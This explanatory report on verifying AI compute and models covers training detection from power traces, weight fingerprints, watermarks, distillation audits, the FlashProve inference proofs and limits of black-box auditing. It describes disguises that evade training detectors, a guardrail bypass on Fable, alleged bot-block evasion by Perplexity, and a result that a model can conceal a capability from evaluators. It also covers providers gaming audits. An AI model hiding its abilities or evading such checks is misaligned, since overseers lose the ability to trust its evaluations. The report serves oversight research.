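| Training, not disguised | 96% | 276 | Almost 100% |

Disguised runs were flagged in 27% of their windows on average, which would make them easy to catch if the rate were the same for every run. In the simulation, however, the same disguise worked far better at some cycle speeds than at others, and 15 of 200 runs set off an alarm in 2% of windows or fewer, so they looked almost the same as an innocent site.

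Kimpson and colleagues used a more flexible test that can raise an alarm at any time. For each window, they estimate p, the probability that an innocent site would score at least as high, and convert it to a factor of 1/(2√p). A score that only 1% of innocent windows reach gives a factor of 5, while an ordinary score gives a factor below 1. The factors average 1 for an innocent site. The verifier multiplies them as the day goes on and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five consecutive factors of 5 would be enough (5^5 = 3,125). If the windows are independent, at most one innocent site in 1,000 ever sets off the alarm, however long the verifier watches.

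When runs used the disguise that hid 73% of windows, this test caught 44% of them within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. It would never have caught most of the remaining 13%. It caught every run that used the costlier disguise within six hours. It raised three false alarms among 2,000 innocent runs (0.15%).

In the earlier example, where 10 of 1,000 data centres were training secretly, only 15% of alarms were real. If all 10 used the best disguise, a test with an 87% detection rate and a 0.1% false alarm rate would flag about nine of them and one innocent site in a day. About nine in ten alarms would then be real.

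By the same arithmetic, a false-alarm rate of 3.06% on 30-second windows of chip-counter data comes to 88 false alarms a day for each chip. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta site with 83,000 AI chips. If those chips did only innocent work like that in Rahman and Tajdari's tests, they would produce about 7.3 million false alarms a day. The verifier could raise the threshold and combine evidence from many chips. But errors on the same innocent job are far from independent, so a real site would need a threshold based on long recordings of its own ordinary work.

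### How firmly the trace is tied to training

The three main studies compare as follows:

| Study | Sensor | Who controls it | Main results | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | Operator, unless special hardware protects them | 98.2% accuracy, but 43–87% detection of the hardest disguises | At most eight chips, and counters assumed honest |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current probe on a chip's cable | Verifier | 97% accuracy, and at least 98% detection of each disguise after the extra rule | A single chip |
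| Kimpson and colleagues | Power meter for a building | Verifier | At least 96% detection at 1% false alarms, and 87% of the best-disguised runs within a day | Simulated data |

Some parts of the trace are more essential to training than others. A developer that trains by today's methods cannot skip the backward pass or the weight update, because without them the model does not learn. It can spread these steps out or mix them with other work, but this slows training by the amount Gargiulo and Kulp measured. The regular pauses are less essential, since they come from the way developers coordinate many chips. Detecting training from a building's power meter depends mainly on these pauses, because the meter cannot show what a single chip is doing.

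Ordinary engineering may weaken that part of the trace. Meta's engineers wrote software that keeps power draw up during the pauses, to protect the grid and their own equipment from the swings. Ardestani and colleagues report that it removed the visible pulses from a large training cluster and slowed training by less than 3%. The software also uses extra electricity, while the best disguise in the simulation needed 93% more compute. Raising the power during pauses never hid a simulated run from the tracker, but neither study tried the tracker on measurements from a site using such software, so nobody knows whether enough of the cycle remains for a meter to detect.

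Batteries or other energy storage could also flatten a building's demand, and *EasyRider* proposes power supplies that do this for each rack of chips. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing the meter between the storage and the chips, where the swings are still visible. A meter there wouldn't reveal swings that software has smoothed out, because the chips themselves then draw steady power. The operator's existing sensors may also be too slow. Those in Meta's racks average power over a full second, so they can't show a one-second cycle.

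Some honest training also falls outside the simulated method's search range of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds per cycle. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of power swings that repeat anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. A verifier could use longer frames to search for slower cycles. Training that does not keep the chips in step at all might have no common cycle to find.

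New disguises are a problem for all three methods. Rahman and Tajdari conclude that the verifier has the advantage, because the classifier caught each disguise reliably once it had examples. But a government that wants to train in secret needs only one disguise that works, and will not supply examples of it. If it obtains a copy of the classifier, it can also test its disguises before using them.

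### Checking for anything undeclared

In another approach, the operator declares what each chip does, the verifier records the current during that work, and any later departure from the recordings raises an alarm. The verifier doesn't need to know what hidden training looks like. Kimpson tested this on one H200 with 23.4 hours of recordings. The declared work was inference with a small model, plus idle time. The system caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in the inference, typically within three seconds.

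It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. That would be nearly three a day per chip, although a single alarm is hard to extrapolate from. The chip was also active for only about half an hour of that time, so the test provides little evidence about false alarms at a busy site.

The weak point is the set of recordings that the system compares against. If the recordings leave out one kind of declared work, the system usually raises constant alarms whenever the chip does that work, so the verifier notices the mistake. But if the operator trains a model during the recording, even briefly, the system can learn to accept training and raise no alarm. Inspectors therefore have to be sure that no training happens while they record. They should also occasionally test the system by running training that closely resembles the declared work, because a system that detects obvious training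 can still miss training that is well hidden.

Recordings also have to cover several days. When Kimpson used recordings from a single day, the system flagged 29% of the same declared work on other days. A cloud company that serves many models would have to declare and record each of them, and Kimpson did not test the method on such a variety of models.

### How much computation took place

Compute thresholds concern the number of operations, which is harder to infer from power than the presence of training. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), the power P of a chip follows the equation

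P = r × F + P₀

where F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy each operation takes, and P₀ is the power used for everything else, such as cooling. A meter shows only P. The operator can change r by using a different number format or different data. On an Nvidia A100, r ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 trillionths of a joule, a factor of about 25. The same electricity bill is therefore compatible with very different amounts of computation.

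The researchers calculated how much work an operator could hide behind declared work without using more energy than the verifier would expect. They measured the hidden work against the machine's capacity, meaning what it could do in the same time at full speed in the declared number format. In the worst case, the operator could hide 1.16 times this capacity. The figure can exceed 1 because the hidden work can use a faster format. A schedule the researchers constructed hid at least 0.41 times the capacity. With the strictest additional checks, including recomputing the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059 times the capacity.

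Even that could let an operator exceed a strict treaty's limit undetected. If the figure for one A100 held for a site that could perform 10^26 operations over some period, the operator could hide up to 5.9 × 10^24 of them. That is below the EU's threshold of 10^25 but almost six times the limit of 10^24 that Scher and colleagues proposed.

This also weakens Rahman and Tajdari's argument that energy will become more important as evidence because training uses three times as much energy per token as inference. The comparison holds when the model, number format and amount of text are known, but a verifier who sees only a power meter knows none of these.

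### What an alarm means

Training produces a regular pattern of high and low power demand that a meter can detect, but other activities can produce the same pattern. Kimpson and colleagues tested five simulated loads that did not train a model, including a scientific program that ran in a repeating cycle, inference requests that arrived at regular intervals, and a chip's own power controller. Three classifiers each flagged all five as training at least 97% of the time. One of the loads performed every step of training and then discarded the updated weights. Its power record is identical to that of real training, so no analysis of the record could tell them apart.

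Secret trainers have no reason to run such a decoy, but innocent operators may well run regular jobs, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. In Kimpson's system, an alarm is even weaker evidence of training, since it shows only that a chip did something undeclared.

An alarm can also correctly detect training without revealing a violation, because many agreements would allow small training runs, which also produce cycles in power use. Inspectors cannot use the building's meter to distinguish a permitted fine-tuning job from the start of a prohibited run unless they also have a good estimate of the job's size.

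The distinction between training and inference may become less useful. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the two could come to look more alike. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from its own attempts at a task, already combines them, since the model spends much of its training time generating answers. None of the three main studies tested reinforcement learning, although it is now a major part of how companies build their best models.

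Even a perfect detector of training would not show what the model can do afterwards. *Can GPU Telemetry Verify LLM Training?*, a small study on one chip, built a detector from training runs of Meta's Llama models and found that it also recognised the training of Qwen, a different family. This helps verifiers, who would not need a separate detector for every model. But it also means that the trace depends on the training method and hardly at all on the content. Training a model to translate recipes could produce the same power record as training one to find software vulnerabilities.

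## Marks that identify a particular model

Regulators can learn almost nothing from a power record about which model a data centre is running, so a rule about one particular model has to identify it in some other way. The simplest way is to name it. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the AI company Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the department's letter imposed a licence requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". The department had no technical category for model weights that it could use instead, because in May 2025 it had rescinded the rule that would have created one. Anthropic responded by withdrawing both models from all customers.

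*White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced* (Gold, 2026) describes Fable as a version of Mythos with extra guardrails for public use. The government acted after a partner, which CNN identified as Amazon, reported a way to bypass the guardrails and give Fable the abilities of Mythos. Anthropic called the method simple and said that other public models had similar weaknesses. In late June the department let certain partners use "the Claude Mythos 5 Model", according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). On 30 June it lifted the requirement for both models in a letter covering "the Mythos or Fable models", with no version number, as quoted in *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026).

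Anthropic added a safeguard against such workarounds before Fable 5 returned, according to an unnamed source in The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. The product that customers got back therefore differed slightly from the one the order had named. Had the order stayed in force, the company and the department could have disagreed about whether it still applied, and the name would not have settled the question. The department has reserved the right to reimpose the requirement.

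A register of models could record their weights instead of their names. But many different sets of weights give exactly the same model.

### Different weights, same function

Consider a network with one input x and two hidden units (units between the input and the output). Each hidden unit multiplies x by a weight w, adds a number b, and replaces a negative result with zero. The network then multiplies each unit's result by a second weight, a, and adds the two products:

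f(x) = a₁ × max(0, w₁x + b₁) + a₂ × max(0, w₂x + b₂)

Suppose that w, b and a are 2, 1 and 3 for one unit and 4, −6 and 5 for the other. For x = 2, the units give 5 and 2, so the output is 3 × 5 + 5 × 2 = 25. The table compares this network with two altered versions:

| Version | Unit 1 (w, b, a) | Unit 2 (w, b, a) | f(1) | f(2) | f(3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2, 1, 3 | 4, −6, 5 | 9 | 25 | 51 |
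| Units swapped | 4, −6, 5 | 2, 1, 3 | 9 | 25 | 51 |
| Units rescaled | 20, 10, 0.3 | 8, −12, 2.5 | 9 | 25 | 51 |

In the rescaled version, w and b are multiplied by 10 for unit 1 and by 2 for unit 2, and each unit's a is divided by the same factor. Both altered versions differ from the original in all six stored numbers, but they give the same output as the original for every x.

*Equivariant Architectures for Learning in Deep Weight Spaces* (2023) credits Hecht-Nielsen with observing in 1990 that swapping hidden units leaves the function unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) gives the general argument. Swapping only changes the order of the terms in a sum. Rescaling works because max(0, αz) = α × max(0, z) for any positive α, so multiplying w and b by α cancels out if a is divided by α. Swapping works with any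 rule the units apply to their input, but rescaling needs a rule with this property. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) notes that two common rules, sigmoid and tanh, lack it.

Ten hidden units have 10! = 3,628,800 equivalent orderings. A layer of 1,000 units has about 4 × 10^2567, and where rescaling is possible, each ordering has infinitely many variants. On a computer, adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result, but this rarely matters in practice.

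### File hashes

A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one digit in the file produces a completely different hash. Two files with the same hash are almost certainly identical, so a match is excellent evidence that a company holds a particular copy of a model. An inspector could use a hash to recognise stolen weights, for instance.

A hash mismatch is evidence of very little, because models that do exactly the same thing can have different hashes, as the three networks in the table do. Anyone who holds the weights could change a listed model's hash with almost no effort, so a hash identifies a copy rather than a capability. Developers also change the hash for legitimate reasons when they fine-tune a model for a customer or quantise it (store the weights with fewer digits to save memory), and a register of hashes would need a new entry each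 time.

### Fingerprints in the weights

A better fingerprint uses quantities that swapping and rescaling cannot change. In all three versions of the example, one unit has w × a = 6 and b/w = 0.5, and the other has w × a = 20 and b/w = −1.5. These numbers determine where the graph of f bends and how sharply. They are function-tied, unlike the hash, because the owner cannot change them without changing the function.

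Fine-tuning changes the function a little, so the verifier has to judge whether two models are too similar to be unrelated. One way is to compare the order of their hidden units. Training starts from random weights, so each hidden unit is equally likely to end up in any position. If two companies independently trained networks with ten hidden units, the chance that the stored order of the units would match better than every other order is 1 in 3,628,800. A fine-tuned copy usually keeps its parent's order, so the verifier could tell it apart from an independently trained network. If the owner has shuffled the units, the verifier must first search for the best match, and the calculation no longer applies in this simple form.

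These comparisons require white-box access to both models. They also establish only that one model descends from the other, and a fine-tuned descendant may have lost the ability that put its parent on the register or gained one that the parent never had.

An owner can instead put a fingerprint in the model's answers by training it to give an odd reply to a secret question. The owner can later test a suspect model by asking it the question, without seeing its weights. Swapping and rescaling don't change the reply, but further training may erase it, and anyone who learns the secret can train an unrelated model to give the same reply.

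### Writing style and watermarks

Models also differ in how they write. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, cite an earlier experiment in which a classifier attributed texts to the right model about 98% of the time, and about 80% of the time when the candidates were a larger and a smaller model of the same series. They then trained classifiers to tell four models from their quantised copies, and accuracy was between 48% and 52%, no better than guessing. Such classifiers therefore can't tell a customer whether a company is serving a cheaper quantised copy. But a regulator may want to recognise a model despite such changes, and it helps that quantisation leaves the style intact.

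A watermark is a statistical pattern that a company deliberately puts into generated text. In the design Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023, software uses the preceding text to label part of the vocabulary "green" and makes the model slightly more likely to choose green tokens. If half of the vocabulary is green, 200 tokens of ordinary text contain about 100 green ones. A count of 130 is 4.2 standard deviations above that, and ordinary text reaches it by chance about once in 90,000 texts. If somebody rewrites half of the watermarked text, the count falls to about 115, which ordinary text reaches about once in 60.

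The software that picks the tokens adds the watermark, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model without it. The watermark is also poor evidence of which model wrote a text. Cai and colleagues note that a company may use the same watermark for several models, and a company that secretly substitutes another model can watermark that model's answers too.

### Self-declared identity

Asking a model what it is often works, because developers train models to state their name. Cai and colleagues found that the answers usually included the model's family and developer, but questions about its size or number format got a correct answer less than 5% of the time. When the researchers gave three other companies' models a hidden instruction that they were Meta's Llama, the models identified themselves correctly much less often.

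Programs that visit websites identify themselves in a similar way. Each request includes a user-agent string, a line of text that names the program, and website owners use it to decide which bots to admit. In August 2025 Cloudflare, a company that protects websites from unwanted traffic, accused the AI search company Perplexity of evading blocks. Cloudflare had set up new websites that disallowed all bots, and Perplexity still answered detailed questions about their contents. According to Cloudflare, when a website blocked Perplexity's declared bots, requests came instead from a program with the user-agent string of an ordinary Chrome browser. Cloudflare counted 3 to 6 million of these requests a day and removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

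Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had mistaken another company's traffic for Perplexity's. It said most of the requests came from customers of BrowserBase, a browser service that Perplexity used for fewer than 45,000 requests a day. It also argued that fetching a page because a user has just asked about it is different from crawling the web to build an index, and that websites should treat such a request like a visit from the user. The user-agent string could not show who had sent the requests, so the two companies argued about network addresses and traffic patterns. Cryptographic signatures would let operators prove which bots are theirs, but an operator disguising its bot as a browser would leave the requests unsigned.

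The marks differ in what a verifier needs and in which changes they survive:

| Mark | What the verifier needs | What it survives | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| File hash | The file | Exact copying | Any change to the file |
| Fingerprint in the weights | The weights of both models | Swapping, rescaling, some fine-tuning | Training a new model from scratch |
| Planted reply | The secret question | Swapping and rescaling | Sometimes further training |
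| Writing style | Many sample answers | Quantisation | Rewriting the answers |
| Watermark | The text and the key | Light editing | Heavy rewriting, or running the model without it |
| Self-declared name | One answer or request | Any change that leaves the declaration alone | A false declaration |

### Detecting distillation

A distilled model can acquire much of its teacher's ability without sharing any of the teacher's weights, so fingerprints in the weights cannot reveal the connection. In February 2026 Google and Anthropic both reported a sharp rise in unauthorised distillation of their models. *Poster* (Chen and Du, 2026), a short paper for a computer security conference in November, tested whether an auditor could tell from a model's behaviour that it had learned from a particular teacher.

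Their method compares the suspect with "shadow models" whose history the auditor knows. The auditor trains 50 shadow models on the teacher's written-out reasoning and 50 on reference answers that did not come from the teacher. Each model then gets a score on each of 500 questions for how well it predicts the teacher's reasoning. For question i, the auditor calculates

λ_i = log (probability of the suspect's score among distilled models / probability of it among independent models)

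and adds up the 500 values. A single question is weak evidence, and a test based on one caught fewer than 10% of distilled models at a false-alarm rate of 5%. The sum separated the two groups perfectly.

The experiment was small. The teacher was a 7-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen, and every suspect and shadow model was fine-tuned from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model. The independent models had all learned from reference answers, so the study doesn't establish whether the test can distinguish one teacher's student from another's.

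Using only 50 shadow models also limits how certain a verdict can be. The auditor calculates a p-value as (1 + k)/51, where k is the number of independent shadow models that score at least as high as the suspect, so it can never be lower than 1/51, or about 2%. This makes the test better suited to a dispute over one suspect than to a search of the whole market. If 10 of 1,000 models on the market were distilled, and the test caught all 10 but wrongly flagged 2% of the others, about 20 of its 30 alarms would be false. Lowering the p-value to 0.1% would take 999 independent shadow models, which would be very expensive for a large suspect.

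Chen and Du also trained suspects on paraphrases of the teacher's reasoning. The evidence was weaker when the teacher wrote the paraphrases, and weaker still when a different model wrote them. The test still flagged all these suspects at a 5% significance level, but their scores lay in the gap between the two groups. Training new shadow models on paraphrases restored a clear separation, though an auditor would have to guess that the suspect's owner had paraphrased the reasoning.

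The method depends on two other demanding assumptions. The auditor must have questions that the suspect's owner asked the teacher. The teacher's owner may find these in its logs if it can identify the customer responsible. The auditor must also train the shadow models in the same way as the suspect.

### When the model tested is not the model served

An evaluator's findings apply only to the model it tested. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), from the research organisation FAR.AI, describes proof of which version is running as a way for auditors to check whether their results are still valid.

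Meta released its Llama 4 Maverick model in April 2025 and advertised its second place on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare the answers of two unnamed models and vote for the better one. An "experimental chat version" tuned for conversation had earned this place, and the public could not download it. Meta had mentioned the experimental version in its announcement, and said that it tries out many variants. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made the difference clearer. When LMArena ranked the released version, it came 32nd. Both versions were called Llama 4 Maverick, so somebody who knew only the name and the score would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the model they could use.

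Companies that sell access to other developers' models have a different motive for substituting models. Serving a smaller or quantised model costs less, and a company may also divert requests to another model when the one a customer chose is overloaded. Customers are unlikely to notice from the answers if the company substitutes the model for only a tenth of requests.

*API-TAIL* (2026), by the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a statistical test for such partial substitution. The auditor sends 200 questions, then runs the claimed model on its own computer to calculate how probable each returned answer was. A token's surprisal is −log p, where p is the probability that the claimed model gave it. Each answer gets the score

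z = Σ (s_t − H_t) / √(Σ σ_t²)

where s_t is the surprisal of the token at position t, and H_t and σ_t² are the mean and variance that the claimed model implies for it. An answer from the claimed model usually scores near zero, while another model's answer tends to contain some very improbable tokens and score higher.

Honest companies choose different settings for a model, such as how much randomness to allow, and rarely publish them. Changing the settings shifts all the scores together, so the test first adjusts for the randomness setting that best centres the scores, then counts the answers that still score above 3. It raises an alarm if the count is higher than nearly all the settings honest companies use would produce.

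The test's false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on 26 services that appeared to be honest. When a substitute model supplied a tenth of the answers, the test detected at least 69% of cases in 13 of 16 combinations of model, substitute and settings. Two earlier tests detected none in the settings where the researchers compared them. An audit costs less than $0.16 in fees and takes a few minutes of computing.

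The hardest substitute to detect was the previous release of the same model. With a typical user's settings, the test detected it 69% of the time when it came from one company's servers but never when it came from the developer's own platform. Even when a quarter of the answers came from that platform, the test detected only 7% of cases. The test also requires the weights of the claimed model, which developers of closed models do not publish. And a company that recognises an auditor's questions can send them to the genuine model.

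### How FlashProve proves which model replied

Cryptography can provide much stronger evidence than statistics, without revealing the weights. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic published FlashProve, a research prototype that it developed with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the company StarkWare. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* describes it as producing a proof that one specific model generated one specific reply. It works as follows:

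1. The provider calculates a commitment from the model's weights and publishes it. A commitment resembles a sealed envelope. The provider cannot later swap the weights inside, and nobody else can read them.
2. Somebody the customer trusts confirms which model the commitment belongs to. An evaluator could do this without seeing the weights, by demanding proofs during its own tests.
3. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider returns a reply.
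4. The provider generates a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, produce this reply.
5. The customer's computer checks the proof against the commitment, the prompt and the reply. The check fails if the reply came from other weights or if somebody altered it on the way.

The customer can check the proof without repeating the model's calculation, because a few random tests can expose a wrong result. Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying matrices (tables of numbers). To check that A × B = C, a verifier can choose a random column of numbers r and compare A × (B × r) with C × r. For matrices with 10,000 rows and columns, this takes about 3 × 10^8 multiplications instead of 10^12, and a wrong C will almost certainly fail. FlashProve's method is more elaborate because the customer never sees the weights, but it also relies on random checks.

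The developers tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. The commitment took about 39 minutes to compute and covers about 16 million requests. Each proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 MB. Checking it takes 17 seconds on 24 processor threads, or 21 seconds on one, and doesn't require a graphics chip. According to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026), an earlier system, VerInf, needed 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens from the same model. FlashProve would need about nine seconds for the same number of tokens, since it handles about 110 tokens a second on one H100 chip.

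Generating the proofs still takes about 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as vLLM, a widely used program for running models, needs to process the same text. A service with a million such requests a day would need about 108 H100 chips running continuously just to generate the proofs, which would total 19 TB a day.

A regulator wouldn't need a proof of every reply. If a provider substitutes another model in a fraction q of its replies and the regulator demands proofs for n of them at random, the chance of catching at least one substitution is

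1 − (1 − q)^n

If a provider substituted a tenth of its replies, 50 proofs would catch it 99.5% of the time, but only 39% of the time if it substituted one in a hundred. The provider must not know in advance which replies the regulator will choose, and an honest provider must always be able to produce the proof.

Honest providers cannot yet always prove which model produced a reply. FlashProve proves the output of a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic and always picks the highest-scoring token. Commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently, and usually pick tokens with some randomness. Ticong reports in *Anthropic Wants to Prove Which AI Model Is Actually Answering You* that the developers compared 192 replies from ordinary floating-point inference with the whole-number version, and no reply matched that version's top choice at every position.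 A looser setting accepts some deviations, but then the proof no longer establishes how the text was generated.

The prototype also handles at most 1,024 tokens and works only for mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of the network for each token. It hides the weights but not the architecture. A proof covers only the tokens that the provider and customer choose to check, and the time needed to generate a proof could leak information about the weights. Anthropic has not announced any plan to use FlashProve in its commercial services.

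Other designs give up some certainty for speed or convenience. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes reducing the work of producing a proof by checking only samples of the computation. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) also checks samples, and it allows for the rounding in ordinary floating-point services. At its default settings, however, a provider could skip just under half of the computation for every reply and still pass. Secure hardware, in which the chip certifies which program it is running, slows a service by only about 3% to 15% according to figures Song cites, but the customer has to trust the chip's maker.

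According to Infobae, Anthropic suggests that FlashProve could help regulators who require companies to serve only approved models. FlashProve could show that a company is serving the approved model, but the approval itself would have to rest on other evidence, because a harmful model can have a valid commitment and its replies can pass every check. The proof also does not establish that the model is as large as it appears. Song cites an attack called Hollow-LLM, in which many of the committed weights are zeros or simple patterns that need hardly any computation.

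The proof also covers only the model, not the filters or instructions a company puts around it. If Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and differ only in such filters, the same commitment would match both, and a regulator could not use a proof to determine which one had replied.

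## What an auditor can establish by questioning a system

Proving which model replied does not show how that model behaves. Auditors usually investigate behaviour by asking the model questions. An auditor with black-box access must judge the whole system from its answers alone, and those answers cover only a tiny part of what users might ask. How far the auditor's conclusion extends beyond the questions asked depends on what else the auditor knows and on whether the company that runs the system (the provider) can recognise the auditor's questions.

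### Audit visibility

Each answer rules out some of the systems the auditor could be dealing with. The auditor cannot tell the remaining systems apart, even if they would behave very differently on questions the auditor has not asked.

Let S be the set of questions asked, and let P(y) be what the auditor perceives of an answer y. An audit sorts all possible systems into groups. Two systems B and C belong to the same group if P(B(s)) = P(C(s)) for every question s in S, where B(s) and C(s) are their answers to s. A property is visible to the audit if no group contains both a system that has the property and one that lacks it.

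For example, take a lender whose software can receive only four applicants: two women, Ann and Beth, and two men, Carl and David. The software approves or refuses each of them, so there are 16 possible systems. An auditor who asks only about Ann and Carl sorts these into four groups of four. If the software approves both, these four systems remain:

| Beth | David | Women's approval rate | Men's approval rate | Gap (women minus men) |
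|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | Approved | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Approved | Refused | 100% | 50% | +50 points |
| Refused | Approved | 50% | 100% | −50 points |
| Refused | Refused | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The auditor now knows that the software approves at least half of the women. The auditor cannot tell whether it treats women and men equally, because the four systems differ on that.

An auditor can tell more systems apart by asking more questions or by judging the answers more skilfully. An auditor who cannot tell a correct chemistry answer from a subtly wrong one, for example, cannot distinguish a system with expert knowledge of chemistry from one that only sounds like an expert.

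### Why a test can show an ability but not its absence

Mahran (2026), in *What Lies Beyond Perception*, builds a theory of evaluation on the distinctions that the auditor and the system under test can each draw. The theory groups together inputs that an observer cannot tell apart. Both the auditor and the system must therefore reach the same conclusions about every input in such a group.

Suppose an auditor can distinguish only red, orange and yellow. In what Mahran calls an echo test, the auditor shows the system a colour and accepts any reply that looks the same. A system that distinguishes a hundred shades can pass by replying with any shade that the auditor sees as the same colour. A system that cannot tell red from orange has to give the same reply to both, so the auditor will reject at least one of its replies.

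If the system passes for every colour, the auditor knows that it draws every distinction the auditor draws. It may draw many more, but its replies would not reveal them. Mahran proves that no other test this auditor could grade would establish more about the distinctions the system draws. Passing also does not show that the system can do a task well, because drawing distinctions is necessary for that but not sufficient.

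The asymmetry arises because a system can ignore a distinction it draws, but it cannot base its replies on one it doesn't draw. A system that draws every distinction a weaker system draws can therefore, in principle, give exactly the same replies as the weaker one. If it does, no auditor who relies on replies alone can tell the two apart.

This is a serious problem for a rule that allows only models without some dangerous ability, because a model that hides the ability will fail the test just as a model that lacks it would. Other researchers had already observed that tests cannot set an upper limit on ability, usually arguing that the tester might not have tried hard enough to bring the ability out. Mahran's result is stronger because no amount of extra questioning can detect an exact imitation. A developer that relies only on test answers to argue that its model lacks an ability has to assume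 that the model was cooperating.

Mahran shows that treating suspicious failures as a sign of concealment can backfire. In the echo test, a detector that flags every failure will flag all the weak systems that hide nothing and miss a strong system that pretends to be the auditor's equal. The detector's designers should also test it on honest weak systems to measure how often it wrongly flags them.

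The theorem proves that a perfect imitation exists, but not that a given model could work out what to reply. To do so, it would need to know how the weaker system behaves, including its typical mistakes. The theory also assumes that the system keeps no memory between questions. Real imitations may be flawed, and an auditor who knows how honest weak systems behave may notice the flaws.

### The audit game

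So far the system has stayed the same throughout the audit. A provider can also change it afterwards. Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, study this as a game:

1. The provider tells the auditor what type of model it uses, such as a decision tree.
2. The auditor asks a set of questions S, and the provider answers with its current model h.
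3. The provider may then switch to any model h' of the same type, as long as h' gives the same answers as h on S.

The condition in the last step reflects the auditor's power to ask the same questions again. On all other questions the provider is free.

The auditor wants to measure demographic parity, the difference between two groups in the share of people who get a favourable decision. This gap runs from −1 to 1. A good audit has to estimate the gap accurately for h and also limit how much it could differ under h'. Godinot and colleagues measure this possible difference by the spread, the largest difference in the gap between any two models that fit the answers. A small spread means the provider cannot change the gap much without contradicting its answers.

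Their main theorem covers a provider whose model is flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. The spread is then

2 − (share of group 1 that the auditor asked about + share of group 2)

In the lending example, the auditor asked about half of the women and half of the men, so the spread is 2 − (0.5 + 0.5) = 1. This matches the table, where the gap ranges from −50 to +50 points, a width of 100 points. If the auditor had asked about only 10% of each group, the spread would be 1.8 out of a possible 2.

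The formula does not depend on which people the auditor picks within each group. An auditor who uses earlier answers to choose later questions therefore does no better than one who picks the same number of people from each group at random. When every pattern of answers is possible, the auditor learns nothing about the answer for Beth from the answer for Ann.

Well-chosen questions do help when the model is simple. Suppose the auditor knows that a lender approves everyone above a certain income and refuses everyone else. With 1,000 applicants sorted by income, the auditor can ask about the middle one, then about the middle of the half that contains the cut-off, and so on. Ten questions are enough to find the cut-off, which determines all 1,000 decisions. The provider can't then change any decision without contradicting an answer or switching to another type of model.

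The theorem assumes yes-or-no decisions, a finite list of possible inputs and an auditor who knows which group each person belongs to. Few real models can produce every possible pattern of decisions, so Godinot and colleagues also consider models that can fit any answers on a limited set of questions and still follow a chosen pattern almost everywhere else. Many large models can do this. They prove a minimum spread for these models that again depends only on the group proportions and the model's error rate. They also analyse a toy model that memorises some answers and refuses everyone else. When it could memorise 500 of 1,000 answers, even the best choice of 300 questions left a spread of about 1.

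The experiments used three datasets, with between 395 and 22,268 people, and 500 settings of four common types of model. The auditor questioned each model about 10% of the people. On the larger datasets, simple linear models left the provider little room for change. Tree-based models, which can memorise far more, left a spread of almost 2 on two of the datasets. None of the models was a language model, but an auditor could grade each of a language model's answers as acceptable or not, and there would be so many possible questions that any audit would cover almost none of them.

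Random audits are still useful despite the theorem. If an auditor tests the system on 200 randomly chosen people from each group, and it approves about half of them, the measured gap in approval rates will usually be within 10 percentage points of the true one. This is fair evidence about the system on the day of the audit. To draw conclusions about later days, the auditor needs to repeat the audit with new questions or get proof that the same model is still in use.

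### When the provider controls the only channel

In the audit game, the provider answers with a model it actually uses. In practice, though, regulators often get a special connection for audits, and the provider can run one model behind it and another for the public, much as Volkswagen's cars behaved differently in the laboratory than on the road. In *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing*, Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues prove that an auditor who has only this connection cannot detect any manipulation that meets the legal threshold.

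The provider knows the questions and how the auditor will score the answers. If no set of answers could pass, every provider fails and the audit is pointless. Otherwise, the provider can send consistent answers that pass, and the auditor sees exactly what an honest and fair provider would have sent. Asking more questions over the same connection doesn't help, because the provider controls those answers too.

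### Scam advertisements in Meta's Ad Library

A Reuters investigation (Carrier Management, 31 December 2025) describes how a company can prepare for questions it expects. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, runs a public database of advertisements called the Ad Library. Japanese regulators were unhappy about scam advertisements and searched the library as a simple test of how well Meta dealt with them. Meta feared that Japan would require it to verify every advertiser's identity.

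According to internal documents quoted in Malay Mail's *‘Not findable’* (2026), Meta's staff identified the keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams in the library. They then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that looked fraudulent. Within a few months they were finding fewer than 100 such advertisements in a week, and none on the last four days of that week. A prominent legislator said publicly that fraudulent advertisements were decreasing, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta added the method to a "general global playbook" for other markets, including the United States, Europe and India.

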